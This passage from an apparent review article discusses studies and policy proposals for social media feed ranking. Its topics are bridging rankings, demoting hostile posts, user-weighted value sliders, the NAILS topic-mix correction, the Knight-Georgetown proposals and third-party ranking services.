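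*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested it and related ideas on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternatives between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election.

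| Ranking | Change to the feed | Significant fall in polarisation by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | Yes |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties | No |
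| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | Yes |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the long-run increase in polarisation in the United States. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

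The effect on engagement was small and varied by platform. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The paper's subtitle, which describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", is therefore accurate only for X.

The results support the whole set of rankings more strongly than they support bridging. Two of the rankings worked individually, but one also demoted toxic posts and the other added news. The three that relied only on bridging or surprise may have had effects too small to detect, and technical delays shortened the trials of two of them.

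The researchers expect such a ranking to have a larger effect if a platform adopted it, because it would also apply on phones and affect users' friends and creators. But creators could learn to game it, for example by adding a compassionate phrase to an attack.

Whoever runs a bridging system has to decide which divide to bridge. A system that looks for agreement between Democrats and Republicans would reward a post that both enjoy because it mocks immigrants. The choice can also go out of date, because the divisions that matter in a country change.

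### Demoting hostile posts on X

The success of the ranking that demoted toxic posts fits an earlier experiment on X. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, they raised or lowered the number of these posts in the ranked feeds of 1,256 volunteers.

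*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* gives the effect on feelings towards the other party as about 2.1 points on the 100-point scale. Seeing more of the posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away. Moehring and colleagues cite this experiment and one other as evidence that alternative rankings reduce engagement by a small to moderate amount.

Ten days is too short to show whether the change lasts or how authors would adapt. The method also gives considerable power to whoever defines hostility, and a government could use it to demote its critics. A post accusing a party of rigging an election may be a smear or an accurate report, and a language model may not be able to classify it correctly from the post alone.

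### Values that users choose

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, whose re-ranked feeds had almost no correlation with X's own, let users choose which values to promote. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

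The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the sum of each rating times its weight. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5. A post about a free bicycle repair day, rated 5 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 5. A cyclist's boast about winning a race, with thanks to the team, rated 2 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores −1.

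In the first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 people two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. People identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the second, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value. Those who changed one value recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several.

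These figures show that the controls have a visible effect, but the researchers measured recognition and effort, not whether people would prefer the new feed or how much they would use it. The posts came from X's ranked feed, so the sliders could reorder what the engagement algorithm had selected but not recover what it had left out.

More sliders would not necessarily help. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool Kolluri and colleagues built with 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But some people in the second experiment found even 19 too many.

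Users choose the weights in this system, but the researchers chose the list of values and a commercial language model interprets it. Replacing the model could change everyone's feed even if nobody moved a slider. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could impose its own weights, for example by setting tradition and lawfulness to 1 for everybody. They also suggest that a system could learn the weights from past behaviour, which would save users effort but bring back the feedback loop that the sliders avoid.

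### Matching a target mix

A publisher may want to set the mix of topics itself. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, offer a method called NAILS that does this without retraining the model. It multiplies the predicted probability that a reader will choose an article by a correction for the article's category:

correction = target share of the category ÷ its current share

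The system then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a news site's model favours crime 50% of the time across all readers, and politics and sport 25% each. The editor wants 25% crime, 50% politics and 25% sport, so each reader's probabilities are multiplied by 0.5 for crime, 2 for politics and 1 for sport, then rescaled to add up to 1. If a reader's probabilities for three articles were 0.5 for crime, 0.3 for politics and 0.2 for sport, they become 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, and politics moves to the top. A sports fan with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 still gets sport first, at 0.76. The editor can also blend the old and new probabilities to soften the change.

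Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. The system became slightly better at predicting clicks when the target was the mix of articles that editors had made available, but generally became worse when the target was an equal share for every category. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how far the target is from what readers want. Because the tests used past data, they do not show what readers would have done with the new lists.

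NAILS adjusts the overall mix of recommendations across readers but does much less to correct each reader's list. The average mismatch between a reader's ten recommendations and the editors' mix fell only from 3.80 to 3.42, where zero is a perfect match. CaliRec, an older method that adjusts each list separately, reduced it to 0.50. Yet when the researchers combined all the lists, NAILS came closer to the editors' mix than CaliRec did, because, as in the urn model, the overall mix can be balanced while individual readers' feeds remain narrow.

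The target in this case at least comes from an identifiable person, the editor. A category quota can still be a poor proxy, because it promotes weak political articles along with good ones, and writers could label a crime story as politics. The corrections also go out of date as the model learns, so the publisher has to keep recalculating them.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

Moehring and colleagues argue that lawmakers have accepted a false choice between today's engagement-based feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones. Chronological feeds reward people who post constantly, can contain more untrustworthy material, and make no sense for a film service such as Netflix. If the only alternative is unpleasant, users return to the engagement-based feed and the company can claim that they prefer it. Moehring and colleagues also say that chronological feeds may expose people to more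 abuse, but the evidence is mixed, since Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 had much less uncivil content.

A recommender system can also use data about a person for purposes other than increasing engagement, such as finding posts in their language or following preferences they have stated. Removing personalisation would make those uses impossible too.

The report's main proposals, written with American free speech law in mind, are that platforms should:

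- publish the data and weights behind their rankings, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build recommenders
- offer a choice of recommenders, at least one of them optimised for long-term value, and give minors such a system by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knows too little about what benefits them
- run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent auditor check them

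The report recommends that other countries extend the long-term default to adults and require platforms to publish samples of the public posts that people see most.

Disclosing team metrics could be especially revealing. If a company judges its engineers by time spent on the app, its stated concern for well-being will probably have little influence on the ranking. Moehring and colleagues recognise that a company could publish one set of metrics and use another, or neglect the old system in a holdout so that the new one looks better. They rely on auditors to catch both.

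Their plan for weights also has a weakness. To protect trade secrets, platforms would report only which quarter of the list each weight falls in. In the earlier example, cutting the reply weight from 5 to 2 reversed the order of the puncture guide and the angry post. On a platform with sixty weights, a change of that size might leave the reply weight in the same quarter, so the public wouldn't see it.

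The proposals also let each platform decide what long-term value means. This suits the variety of services and may help a law survive in court, but it lets the company whose feed drifted choose the target again. According to the report, outsiders can still survey users for widespread regret or loss of control. Publishing such findings would pressure a company but not force it to act, and Facebook was slow to act even on its own data about "angry" reactions.

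### Letting someone else rank the feed

A platform can also let other organisations do the ranking. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe how the social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms, and how outside tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help people build their own. On Mastodon, a decentralised network, users can join servers with different rules for selecting and moderating posts. To change feeds on Facebook and X, researchers have relied on browser extensions, which cannot change the feed in a phone app.

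This arrangement separates the choice of target from the company that hosts the posts. Someone who dislikes a ranking can replace it without losing their friends, so ranking services face pressure that a dominant platform does not. But most users would probably keep the default, as they do with other settings. An outside service might also need to know what its users read, in which case they would have to trust another company with that information.

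Competition between ranking services would not guarantee better targets. A service funded by advertising would have the same reason as a platform to maximise viewing time, and one run by a political group could hide the other side's posts from users who would be glad not to see them. The host could still influence every feed by deciding which posts to make available. A popular ranking service could also be sold, and the new owner could change its weights as freely as Elon Musk could change Twitter's. Users who noticed the change could leave more easily than they could leave Twitter.
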